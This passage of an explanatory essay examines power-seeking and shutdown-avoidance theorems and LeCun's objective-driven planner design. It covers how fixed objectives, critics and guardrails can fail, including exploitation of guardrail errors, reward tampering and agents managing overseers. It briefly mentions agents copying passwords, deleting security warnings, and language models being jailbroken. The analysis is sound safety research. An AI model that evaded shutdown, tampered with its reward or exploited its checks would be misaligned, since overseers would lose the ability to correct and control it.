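The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would want that power, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such power.

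This exception may apply more often than it seems to, because whether power is absolute depends on which outcomes are being considered. If they are just the possible states of one company's server, an administrator's password gives close to absolute power over them. An agent whose goal concerned only that server would have a reason to want the password even if it had no hope of controlling the world.

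### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Arguments for catastrophe need the third claim. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

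This is a good reason not to infer what an agent will do from what would help it. But Thorstad leaves the bank alone because his other values outweigh the money, and whether a machine has such values depends on how people built it. He argues that language models understand morality well enough to avoid crude misreadings of their instructions. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer to a direct question is weak evidence of what a model will do many steps into a difficult task, but it does count against the idea that a model must take every goal literally.

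Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, which falls far short of disempowering humanity. Power in their sense is just as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. Tarsney makes a related point with the example of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has taken it from anyone else. These objections are correct as criticisms of arguments that AI will cause human extinction. But losing control of an agent takes much less, because an agent that evades a single shutdown to finish its work has already gone beyond its assigned task.

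One of his objections is a thought experiment in which designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that under most reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as good as going anywhere else. Either designers can solve the shutdown problem by building Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict what it would do.

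The second answer is more plausible, and it weakens the counting argument. A robot rewarded only for delivering coffee gets zero reward in every Dreamland state, however many there are. But it will avoid Dreamland, as it avoids its off switch, because either would stop it from delivering coffee. Russell's argument about a particular goal therefore still holds, but the claim about most goals becomes harder to interpret.

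Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that would make him a criminal, without making him more dangerous. Likewise, a machine that learned its values from reasonably good training didn't get them by random rearrangement.

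The best reply to Thorstad's objection is to count only the goals that training could have produced. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar did this in a 2023 paper. As Clark describes it, they argued that an agent that has learned a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers part of the objection because it no longer gives every rearrangement equal weight. However, it still assumes that the agent has learned a goal, and it is a mathematical argument, not an experiment on trained agents.

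### The cost of a human veto

Clark's own argument doesn't rely on counting goals. If people hold a veto over an agent, they may stop it before it succeeds, which lowers its expected success. A 2 per cent chance of a veto that would destroy half the goal's value lowers the goal's expected value by 1 per cent. Clark calls this reduction a discount and argues that it applies to any goal that requires the agent to keep operating and doesn't depend on the welfare of the people who hold the veto. The agent would be better off without the veto, but it has an incentive to weaken it only if doing so would lower the expected value by less than the discount does.

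The argument so far resembles Omohundro's and Russell's. Clark extends it to machines with good goals. An agent that wants everyone to flourish has no reason to destroy humanity, but it might still want to manage the few people who can stop it, for example by influencing them or making itself indispensable. Suppose it counts the welfare of eight billion people equally, and that capturing an overseer wipes out that person's welfare and harms nobody else. If removing the risk of an override recovers 1 per cent of the most its goal can achieve, Clark's condition implies that at least 1 per cent of the population, or 80 million people, would have to hold the power to override it before the harm to them outweighed the gain. The exact threshold depends on stipulations that Clark says no evidence supports, including one that sets the most the goal can achieve equal to everyone's combined welfare.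 Even without these stipulations, an agent that simply adds up welfare will give little weight to a handful of overseers.

All this assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled, so that an override gives it no information about what it should want and corrects none of its mistakes. Clark accepts that it is unclear how many real agents are like this. An assigned task usually isn't settled, since a traveller who tells her agent to stop booking has changed what she is asking for. Her veto is an obstacle to an agent that fixed its goal when she first spoke, but not to one whose goal is to do what she now wants.

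### What a real agent would have to be like

These results apply to a real agent only if its horizon extends past the point at which people might stop it. That is more likely for an agent that manages all of a traveller's trips than for one that books a single flight.

The agent must also choose its actions by their outcomes. A model that has learned to follow certain procedures is closer to the Montezuma's Revenge player that chooses by moves, and for such a player the theorem can imply a tendency towards death as easily as towards survival. An agent that chooses by outcomes will still accept shutdown if it values something else, such as avoiding a penalty, keeping a rule or respecting the user's wish to stop it, more than what it would gain by staying on.

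Finally, it needs an opportunity. In the robot example, the robot can avoid shutdown from the start simply by choosing to. A real agent would have to know about its off switch, have some way around it, and expect the attempt to be worth the risk. Broader permissions make this condition easier to meet.

The counting theorems don't quite fit either of the main kinds of system. A planner of the type LeCun recommends does choose by outcomes, but its engineers know its objective, so they can examine what it favours without counting the alternatives. Nobody can simply read off a language-model agent's goal, which is the kind of ignorance the theorems were meant to handle. But the theorems count goals made by shuffling rewards among outcomes, and training doesn't pick goals that way. The theorems show that a machine wouldn't need a survival instinct to avoid shutdown, but not how likely any particular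 machine is to avoid it.

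## How are fixed objectives meant to keep a planner on task?

Because a trained network's goal is hard to read, LeCun proposes building planners with an objective that engineers write down and the planner cannot change. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a full design of this kind, which he now calls objective-driven AI. He presented the design as a combination of other people's ideas, many of them from control engineering. His April 2026 slides still describe it as the long-term vision of AMI Labs.

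### One planning cycle

Suppose a household robot has to carry a tray of glasses from the kitchen to the dining table. Its perception module uses camera images to estimate the state of the world, such as where the robot, the table and any people are. Only part of the scene matters for the task, and a module called the configurator directs perception to that part. The configurator also adjusts the other modules to the task and, most importantly, sets the cost that the robot will try to lower.

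The actor module then proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state after each one. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun compares to a level of discomfort, and adds up the numbers. The actor repeats this process to find a sequence with a lower total, until it selects one. If small changes to an action make small changes to the cost, the actor can calculate which way to adjust it. Otherwise it needs a search method such as the tree search that chess programs use.

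The robot carries out only the first action or two of the best sequence, then looks again and makes a new plan from where it is. Engineers call this model-predictive control and have used versions of it since the 1950s. LeCun's version differs in that the robot learns its world model and part of its cost from data. After every action, the robot stores the states and their costs in short-term memory, and later uses them to improve its cost estimates.

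### The formulas

The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers write and learning never changes. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives avoiding wasted energy as an example. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, a network that learns to predict the intrinsic costs that will follow from a state. To train it, the system takes an old state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between the critic's prediction and that cost. If glasses have often broken soon after the tray tilted, the critic learns to give a tilted tray a high cost before anything breaks. Both IC and TC are weighted sums of simpler costs, and the configurator sets the weights.

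The world model computes each state from the one before it, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). The planner then has to solve this problem:

choose a[0], …, a[T−1] to minimise C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]),

subject to G(s[t]) ≤ 0 for every t from 1 to T

T is the horizon, and G is a guardrail function that is positive for any forbidden state. The 2022 paper counts guardrails among the intrinsic costs. LeCun's 2024 Harvard slides show them separately from the task objective and apply them to the whole predicted trajectory, so a plan can't pass through a forbidden state on its way to a good one.

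In the tray example, suppose the intrinsic cost is 1 for each step in which the robot moves and 0 for each step in which it waits. The critic's estimate is the number of metres left to the table, and the robot can move up to two metres per step. A child is playing near the direct route, and the guardrail forbids any state in which the robot is within 50 cm of a person.

| Plan | Cost of step 1 | Cost of step 2 | Cost of step 3 | Total | Closest to the child | Result |
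|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the table | 1 + 3 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 7 | 20 cm | Excluded |
| Go round the kitchen island | 1 + 4 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 0 | 9 | 150 cm | Chosen |
| Wait for the child to move, then go straight | 0 + 5 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 1 | 11 | 90 cm | Allowed, but costs more |

The robot takes its first step towards the island and plans again. If the child has since run that way, the new predictions will show it, and the guardrail will exclude the route that was previously best.

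LeCun describes guardrails in two ways that are not equivalent. In the 2024 slides they are objective terms, which the planner would add to the total, but in the 2026 slides the planner searches for actions "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests a strict limit. If the guardrail only added a penalty of 1.5 for passing too close to the child, the direct route would total 8.5 and the robot would take it. The coffee robot's penalty for disabling its switch failed in the same way once the job reached 24 steps. A strict limit on disabling the switch would work at any horizon if somebody wrote it and the world model recognised the forbidden state.

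Real predictions are uncertain, so the world model is supposed to produce several possible futures. According to the Harvard slides, the planner can then prepare for the average case or the worst case. If the child runs towards the island in one predicted future out of 20, a robot that checked only the average distance would still go that way, while one that checked the worst case would wait. But checking every future soon becomes impractical, because three possibilities at each step produce 59,049 futures after ten steps. The planner therefore has to sample or prune them, and even a worst-case check covers only the futures it examined.

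For longer tasks, such as the trip to Paris, LeCun wants several levels of planning, with each level setting subgoals for the one below. The Harvard slides show guardrails at every level. A planner like this produces instrumental goals as a normal part of its work, so LeCun can claim that every subgoal serves the task above it, but not that the planner has no instrumental goals. In the 2022 paper, he leaves open how the configurator should learn to divide a task into subgoals, and he calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the design.

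### The safety claim

The strongest form of LeCun's claim is that such a planner can't acquire a final goal that people didn't give it. People write the objective, and nothing the planner does can change it. In the 2022 paper, LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", so that behaviour can't drift. The planner also checks each plan against the guardrails before acting on it, including plans for situations that never came up in training. The design has no other source of motivation. The planner chooses between plans by comparing their total costs, so a consideration that doesn't change any total can't change what the planner does.

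Fixed objectives are meant to prevent behavior like that of the travel agent that copied a password during one task and deleted a security warning during the next. In LeCun's design, the objective for tidying a mailbox would not include keeping access to it, so the planner would gain nothing by hiding the copied password, even if its memory still held the login. An engineer who wondered why the planner had deleted a message could look up the plans it compared and the score of each, whereas a language model leaves no such list.

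This is a good reason to think a planner won't form lasting goals that nobody assigned, but a weaker reason to think it won't use unauthorised means. A planner could still use a colleague's discount code if no guardrail covered it, because the code lowers the price of the trip. Critics also question whether engineers can specify the right objectives.

The claim is about where a machine's goals come from, so it allows for goals that would cause trouble. The intrinsic costs that LeCun suggests for robots include costs for low energy reserves and dangerous surroundings, which would amount to built-in self-protection. He also mentions curiosity, enjoyment of human company and praise, and a drive to take actions with an observable effect. He expects such machines would inevitably have the equivalent of emotions. Engineers would choose all of these drives and could leave them out, so they don't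 contradict the claim. But a planner that received them would have goals beyond its assigned task from the start.

Some parts of the design are also less fixed than the word "immutable" suggests. The critic learns from stored experience, so what the robot remembers can change one of the two parts of the cost it minimises. The configurator sets the weights on the intrinsic costs, and a weight of zero would turn a guardrail off without changing the guardrail itself. LeCun warns in the 2022 paper that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the guardrails hard to control. He suggests keeping those adjustments simple and leaving the flexible ones to the critic.

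The paper also describes a faster way of acting that skips planning. Because planning takes a lot of computation, the agent can train a separate network to imitate the plans it has already made. That network chooses an action directly from the state without using the world model or the cost, so no guardrail checks the action first. The safety claim holds for such an agent only if engineers add a separate check on these actions, or if the agent always plans when it could do harm.

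### The contrast with language models

LeCun thinks developers of language models have little to rely on except fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of good behaviour. In his conversation with Manyika, he points out that developers can train a model on common questions but never on all of them, so some prompt will always differ enough from the training examples to produce nonsense. The Chinese finance site JRJ (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主杨立昆* that he made a similar point about safety in Seoul. Users can jailbreak a language model, or get round its limits with carefully worded prompts, and fine-tuning alone can't fully prevent this. An objective-driven system would instead evaluate its safety constraints before each action.

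The Harvard slides also contain a mathematical argument that language models are "not controllable". If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability e of making the answer wrong, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37 per cent of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1 per cent. This argument is now less convincing because it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, whereas current models can check and correct their work. LeCun himself told the Seoul audience that AI can now prove mathematical theorems.

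LeCun's point about untrained situations is better, but it doesn't follow that language-model agents have no checks at run time. The software around the model can refuse a proposed action, and LeCun blames this year's incidents on poor containment of this kind, telling Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them. A planner has the advantage of being able to check an action's consequences too. For example, a rule against deleting backups will stop a command that deletes them, but may miss a change to a schedule that lets them expire next month. A planner would predict the missing backups and reject the plan, but only if its world model were good enough.

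### Laws and jet engines

According to a critic commenting on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun thinks people need not worry about aligning machines because they already align humans through morality and governments through laws. The critic objects that many people hurt others and that people break laws all the time. This is true, but a strict guardrail would work differently from most laws. A speeding fine adds to the expected cost of driving fast, which some drivers accept, while a strict guardrail would remove the forbidden plan from the planner's options. The comparison fits drafting better, because legislators and engineers both have to describe in advance what they want to forbid, and will leave gaps.

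LeCun expects engineers to close those gaps gradually. The same post quotes him comparing worry about the alignment of superhuman AI now to worry about the safety of turbojets in 1920. He predicts "iterative refinement", as with cars and aeroplanes, in which mistakes may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports a similar comparison with aviation, in which safety comes from careful engineering and regulation. He repeated in Seoul that building such safety constraints is hard but still an engineering problem.

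Gradual improvement requires people to change the objective between versions. "Immutable" can therefore only mean that nobody changes it while the machine is running, and engineers must still be able to stop the machine and install a better version. The comparison with aviation also assumes that early failures will be small enough to learn from. This was true of aircraft prototypes, which makers could crash and investigate, but whether it is true of objective-driven AI depends on what its prototypes can do.

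### What these planners can do so far

The most detailed results are for a robot-arm planner that LeCun helped develop at Meta, reported in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict hidden parts of a scene. The network predicts an abstract representation, which can leave out unpredictable details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict how the representation changes when the arm moves. The resulting world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, was trained without any rewards or labels showing which attempts had succeeded.

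A person sets the task by giving the planner a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

E(a[1], …, a[T]) = ‖P(a[1], …, a[T]; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here s is the arm's current position, z is the representation of the current camera image, and P is the world model's prediction after the actions. The formula adds up the absolute differences between that prediction and z_goal, the representation of the goal picture. The planner samples 800 candidates, uses the best ones to decide where to sample next, and does this for ten rounds. It takes 16 seconds to choose one movement, then carries it out and starts again.

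The formula covers only the task part of LeCun's design. It has no intrinsic cost, critic or guardrail. Assran and colleagues did limit each movement to about 13 cm, but they did so because larger movements were unlike most of the training data.

The researchers tested the planner on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each. For comparison, they also tested Octo, a model they had trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

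| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These results are impressive for an arm in an unfamiliar room, and they support LeCun's view that a machine can plan with a world model learned mostly from watching. By comparison, a planner built on Cosmos, a model that generates video, needed four minutes per movement and never picked up and placed either object.

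In these timed tests, the planner planned only one action ahead, or about a quarter of a second of movement in the training videos. Picking up and placing an object took longer, but people had already divided the task. They gave the planner one picture of the object in the gripper, another of it near its destination and a third of it in place. The planner worked towards these for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. Without the intermediate pictures, it would have had to plan much further ahead, which Assran and colleagues say is difficult because prediction errors build up with every step and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. Even with only five choices per step, there are about 3.8 trillion possible sequences of 18 steps.

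LeCun has since left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion to build world models at AMI Labs (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In his April slides, he promises agents with persistent memory that plan long sequences of actions at several levels and are "controllable and safe". The results he showed were more modest, including LeWorldModel, a newer world model with some planning results, and robot planners that choose actions by the distance between the predicted state and a target. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that new preprints from his circle showed that current models are still brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article from September, describes AMI Labs as secretive about its progress. LeCun told Manyika that an unpublished advance isn't research, because the people who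 made it may be fooling themselves.

None of these planners has faced a task long enough to provide evidence about the dispute. Even the ten-step coffee errand requires planning further ahead than the robot arm did. An arm that plans one movement at a time gains nothing by protecting its off switch or collecting resources, so its failure to do either is not evidence that LeCun is right. The experiments also did not test his guardrails, because the planner had none. A relevant test would give a planner a job lasting hours or days, memory that carried over between tasks, and some way to do the job better by breaking a guardrail.

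## Where can fixed objectives and guardrails fail?

A planner with a fixed objective will keep pursuing it even if it is bad. In LeCun's design, people write the intrinsic cost and the guardrails, while the critic and the world model learn from data. An error in any of these four parts could lead the planner away from its assigned task, even though its objective never changes.

### The wrong objective

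Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed case against the intrinsic cost in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect a machine to be both controllable and capable of human-level scientific research.

Byrnes starts with the drives that LeCun suggests for robots. A robot penalized for low energy has a reason to make sure it can recharge without anyone's permission. A robot penalized for damage has a reason to gain control over people who might damage it, and a curious one has a reason to get away from dull work. Byrnes thinks deleting these drives wouldn't be enough. A machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and instrumental convergence also applies to useful objectives such as designing a better solar cell.

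Byrnes also works out how engineers might build the social drives LeCun proposes, such as a liking for human company and praise and a dislike of human pain. People watch the robot's video and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are happy, praising the robot or in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the engineers freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. A robot that strapped people to beds and gave them heroin until they deliriously thanked it could then get the highest ratings for company, joy and praise, and the lowest for pain. Because the network is immutable, it would keep giving those ratings.

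Byrnes admits that he is guessing at what LeCun meant, since the 2022 paper describes these drives in only a few phrases. His argument shows that we don't yet have good reason to be confident in the design, but it doesn't show that every possible objective would fail. The heroin example also depends on giving a machine broad drives. The trip agent's objective counts hours, so drugging people can't lower it, and a missing guardrail is the more likely mistake.

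LeCun answers that engineers will find such mistakes and fix them, as they did with jet engines. Byrnes doubts that this one would be easy to fix even with a reproducible example, because nobody has a general way to make a network robust against inputs chosen to fool it. He also rejects the excuse that a vision paper can leave the details for later. He writes that if people proposed to engineer a new intelligent species, they should settle whether it would care about people before going ahead with the rest of the work. Settling this first matters less for a robot arm that moves cups than for the human-level machines LeCun expects to follow.

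A better world model would not help with these failures of objectives and guardrails. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, separates hazards that the objective leaves out from hazards that the model underestimates, and notes that planning can fail even when the physical predictions are accurate.

### A critic that learns the wrong lesson

The planner sees intrinsic costs only as far ahead as it simulates. For anything later, it depends on the critic's estimate.

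Suppose the tray robot's intrinsic cost is 10 for each broken glass. Its critic gives a tilted tray a high cost because, in every kitchen where the robot practised, glasses broke only after a tilt. Then someone spills oil on the tray, and the glasses start sliding towards the edge. They will fall in six steps, but the robot plans only three steps ahead. Tipping the tray the other way would save them, but the critic gives that tilt a high cost too, so the robot keeps the tray level until the glasses fall off.

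In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. For example, a robot penalised for breaking glass might pursue a proxy goal, keeping its tray level, even though the code for that penalty is unchanged.

The critic can correct some of its errors because it keeps learning. In his April slides, LeCun recommends reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, to adjust the world model or the critic. After the accident, the robot's memory contains a level tray followed by several costs of 10, and the critic's estimate improves. This works if mistakes do little harm and the robot actually makes them. But some errors keep the robot away from the evidence that would correct them. If the critic wrongly rates the cellar as dangerous,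 the planner will avoid it and never record the low costs there.

Byrnes adds that a planner searches for whatever its critic underrates. An engineer would see such a plan as exploiting an edge case, but the planner would score it as a brilliant solution. Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing unfamiliar plans, but expects the obvious versions of this penalty to cripple the machine's ability to learn and invent.

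Some evidence suggests that learned estimates mislead planners even without this spiral. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners' predicted returns in a simulated navigation task with their actual returns. The predictions included a learned value for the plan's final state, which serves a similar purpose to the critic. With a horizon of ten steps, every planner overestimated its return, by between 2.05 and 2.19 points. The researchers expected this because they had fitted the value to the better outcomes in the data. They had also suspected that a gradient-based optimiser would exploit the model's errors more than random sampling does, but found no evidence of this when they combined the optimiser with sampling.

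### Searching for the guardrail's mistakes

A guardrail checks predicted states, so an unsafe plan can pass if the world model predicts its results incorrectly or if the guardrail classifies a correctly predicted unsafe state as safe.

Suppose a planner considers 10,000 plans, of which 2,000 are unsafe. The guardrail passes every safe plan and misses 0.5 per cent of the unsafe ones, so ten unsafe plans get through along with 8,000 safe ones. A person who picked one of these at random would get an unsafe plan about once in 800 tries. But the planner picks the plan that scores best on the task. If the unsafe plans score best, as they may when the guardrail forbids a shortcut, the planner will pick one of the ten every time.

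The size of the search also matters. In the table, the guardrail and the share of unsafe plans stay the same, and each miss is assumed to be independent.

| Plans considered | Unsafe plans | Unsafe plans expected to pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

Extra computing power can therefore make a planner less safe even if its guardrail stays the same. The V-JEPA 2 robot arm sampled 8,000 candidates for each movement, so the bottom row is plausible. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 2,000 unsafe plans, the guardrail could miss only about one unsafe plan in 200,000. Real searches may be less safe than the table suggests, because they look for new candidates near the best ones so far, and one missed plan can lead them to others like it. However, the ten unsafe plans the guardrail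 missed do no harm if the best plan is safe.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners exploit errors in their world models. They tested three published models, two of which, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, appear in LeCun's April slides. In the Wall task, an agent must go through a door between two rooms. The planner evaluates 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, a search much like the V-JEPA 2 arm's. On 148 problems, the researchers carried out the planner's current plan after every round.

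The plans succeeded on 56 per cent of the problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. Meanwhile the predicted cost kept falling, so the plans looked better by the planner's own estimate as they got worse in practice. By the end of the normal 30 rounds, the planner had lost 52 per cent of the problems it had solved at some point. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8 per cent or less.

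The predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones on Wall no better than chance, and other scores based on the predicted states did little better. Restricting actions to the range seen in training helped only partly, because some failing plans combined actions within that range in ways the model mispredicted.

Proponents of LeCun's approach have good answers to many of these problems. Tian and colleagues traced the errors on Wall to faulty position labels in the training data, which made the model predict that actions move the agent only half as far as they do. Correcting the labels raised success from 39 to 82 per cent. They also raised success to 76 per cent without changing the world model, by adding a small second network that infers the sum of the actions between each pair of predicted states. The planner then penalises plans that don't match, which adds at most 3 per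 cent to planning time. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, recommends retraining the model on the trajectories that the planner produces.

Replanning after every few actions also helps. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after ten rounds and allows a second plan. Under this procedure, the planner solved 88 per cent of the problems without the repair and 89 per cent with it. A second plan is enough when the first only leaves the agent in the wrong room, but it can't undo a collision or a payment.

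These planners had task costs but no guardrails. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested something closer to a guardrail. Its planner steers a ball through a small maze containing a block that appears in the camera image but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. A safety filter checks each proposed action, and the ball brakes if the filter rejects it. The researchers set all three of their filters to let through about 2 per cent of hazardous actions in test data. One filter used the planner's own representation of the scene, one used a representation trained for both prediction and safety, and one used a separate network trained only on safety.

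| What the filter uses | Reached the goal | Stopped short | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| The planner's representation | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| A jointly trained representation | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| A separate safety network | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| The true positions | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The first two columns cover the 109 runs in which the ball could reach the goal, and the last two cover all 150.

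The separate network removed most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. The filter on the planner's representation met its 2 per cent target overall, but missed 15 per cent of the hazards that the block caused, because the representation had left out the block. When Mootz and colleagues tested this filter on 600 pairs of scenes in which only the block's position made an action dangerous or safe, it classified both scenes in every pair the same way.

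An average error rate can therefore hide a blind spot, and a planner that benefits from exploiting the blind spot is likely to find it. The filters' statistical guarantee covers only actions like the random ones in the test data, and the researchers leave actions chosen by a planner for future work. The results also suggest that engineers could improve LeCun's design by giving the guardrails separate access to the camera image. His slides attach them to the world model's predicted states, which resembles the setup of the filter that missed the block.

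Another remedy is to adjust the filter while the machine runs. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) does this using estimates of the world model's recent prediction errors, and reports better safety than existing methods in simulation and on real robots. Its guarantee assumes that the robot's runs resemble the data used to set the filter. The filter's own interventions can break that assumption if those data contain no examples of recovery.

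*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that language-model agents did not become steadily safer as they relied more on a world model's predictions. Guardrails that used the predictions as constraints could help, but the benefit varied between models and environments. These guardrails could also reduce the number of tasks that agents completed, and they cost much more to run.

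### Penalties and strict limits

A guardrail that detects every unsafe plan can still fail if it only penalises those plans instead of ruling them out, as the coffee robot's did on long jobs. To set a large enough penalty, engineers must know the most that a violation could ever save. They don't need to know this to set a strict limit.

However, strict limits can leave the planner with no permitted action. If a child runs up to the tray robot and stops 30 cm away, the robot has already broken its 50 cm rule, and standing still would go on breaking it. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what the robot should do when every plan is forbidden. Mootz and colleagues use braking as a backup. They count an action as safe only if the ball can brake afterwards without hitting anything, so a ball that starts in a safe position always has a safe option left. This is harder to arrange for an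 aircraft, which can't just stop.

Even with a backup, strict limits can make a machine much less useful. In the maze, the two worse filters stopped most runs before the ball reached its goal. A company whose product behaved like that would face pressure to loosen the limits.

Uncertainty blurs the difference between penalties and limits. A realistic world model gives most plans at least a small chance of harm, so a rule that allowed no risk would forbid nearly everything. Engineers might instead allow a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step. Over a 500-step job, a robot would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one violation.

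Another common method puts a budget on the expected total harm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, points out that such a budget can't certify that any individual action is safe. A budget of one unit of harm per job would allow a minor scratch on every job, but also a disaster of 1,000 units on one job in 1,000. For rules such as "don't disable the off switch" or "don't spend more than $1,200", a strict limit is better, because the agent can nearly always stop and ask.

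### Tampering with the measurement

An agent might change how its success is measured instead of doing its task, as the chess robot could by raising its own win counter. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) worked out when an agent has a reason to do this, and distinguished altering the reward function from altering the information that function receives.

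In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The agent's designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user standing in the grid, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain squares. The best possible agent's behavior depends on how it evaluates the future.

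| How the agent scores future states | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward function in force at that time | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| By its current function, allowing for the effect of a new function on its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current function, ignoring that effect | Doesn't avoid the user, so it ends up collecting diamonds |
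| By what it believes the user wants | Goes to the user to find out, then collects diamonds |

LeCun's planner scores predicted states with its current cost function, so it belongs in the second or third row. It has no incentive to rewrite that function to get easy scores, because it would use the current function to score the results of the rewrite. This supports LeCun, since the planner lacks this incentive even if someone leaves the code unlocked. But in the second row, the agent still has an incentive to protect a wrong objective from correction.

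Everitt and colleagues prove these results under assumptions that can fail. They assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world, not later versions of itself. The first assumption fails if others can inspect the function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The result in the second row also assumes that changes to the function carry no information about what will happen in the world.

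Protecting the function isn't enough if the agent can change the function's inputs. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. A planner like the V-JEPA 2 arm, which works towards a picture of the finished job, could in principle hold a photograph of that job in front of its camera. The real arm planned one short movement at a time and had no photograph to hold up.

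The remedy is to score the agent's estimate of the state of the world instead of the raw image. An estimate that correctly identifies the image as a photograph would still place the cup on the floor. LeCun's cost module already uses an estimated state of the world, which helps if that state includes the cup's real position and the module scores it correctly.

A fixed cost function can become a problem because the world model keeps learning. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a 90 per cent probability to being in the first of two states and stores this as (0.9, 0.1). If a later version stores the same probabilities in reverse order, as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged cost function will favour the opposite behaviour. Engineers would have to freeze the representation that the cost function uses, or update the function whenever the representation changes.

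*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent that learns its goal from rewards has a reason to take control of them. Suppose a traveller clicks "good" after every successful trip. The agent's records fit both the goal of arranging good trips and the goal of getting clicks registered. No observation can rule out the second goal, so the agent has a reason to gain control of the clicks.

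This conclusion also assumes that the agent is at least as good as a human at working out where its rewards come from, and that it doesn't start with a strong bias towards the intended interpretation. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* explains that the argument also assumes the agent has a wide range of possible actions and can beat less capable opponents who try to stop it. An agent that met all these conditions would be far more capable than the planners tested so far.

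LeCun's planner doesn't fit the argument directly, because its engineers write the cost function, so the planner doesn't have to infer it from rewards. The ambiguity returns if they train part of the cost function on human ratings, as in Byrnes's example. For agents that do learn from rewards, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proposes a design in which events in the outside world have no effect on the reward. Under a formal assumption, the agent eventually learns this and has no incentive to interfere with the outside world. The design would suit a question-answering agent better than a flight-booking agent, which has to change something in the outside world to do its job.

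### Do these failures create new goals?

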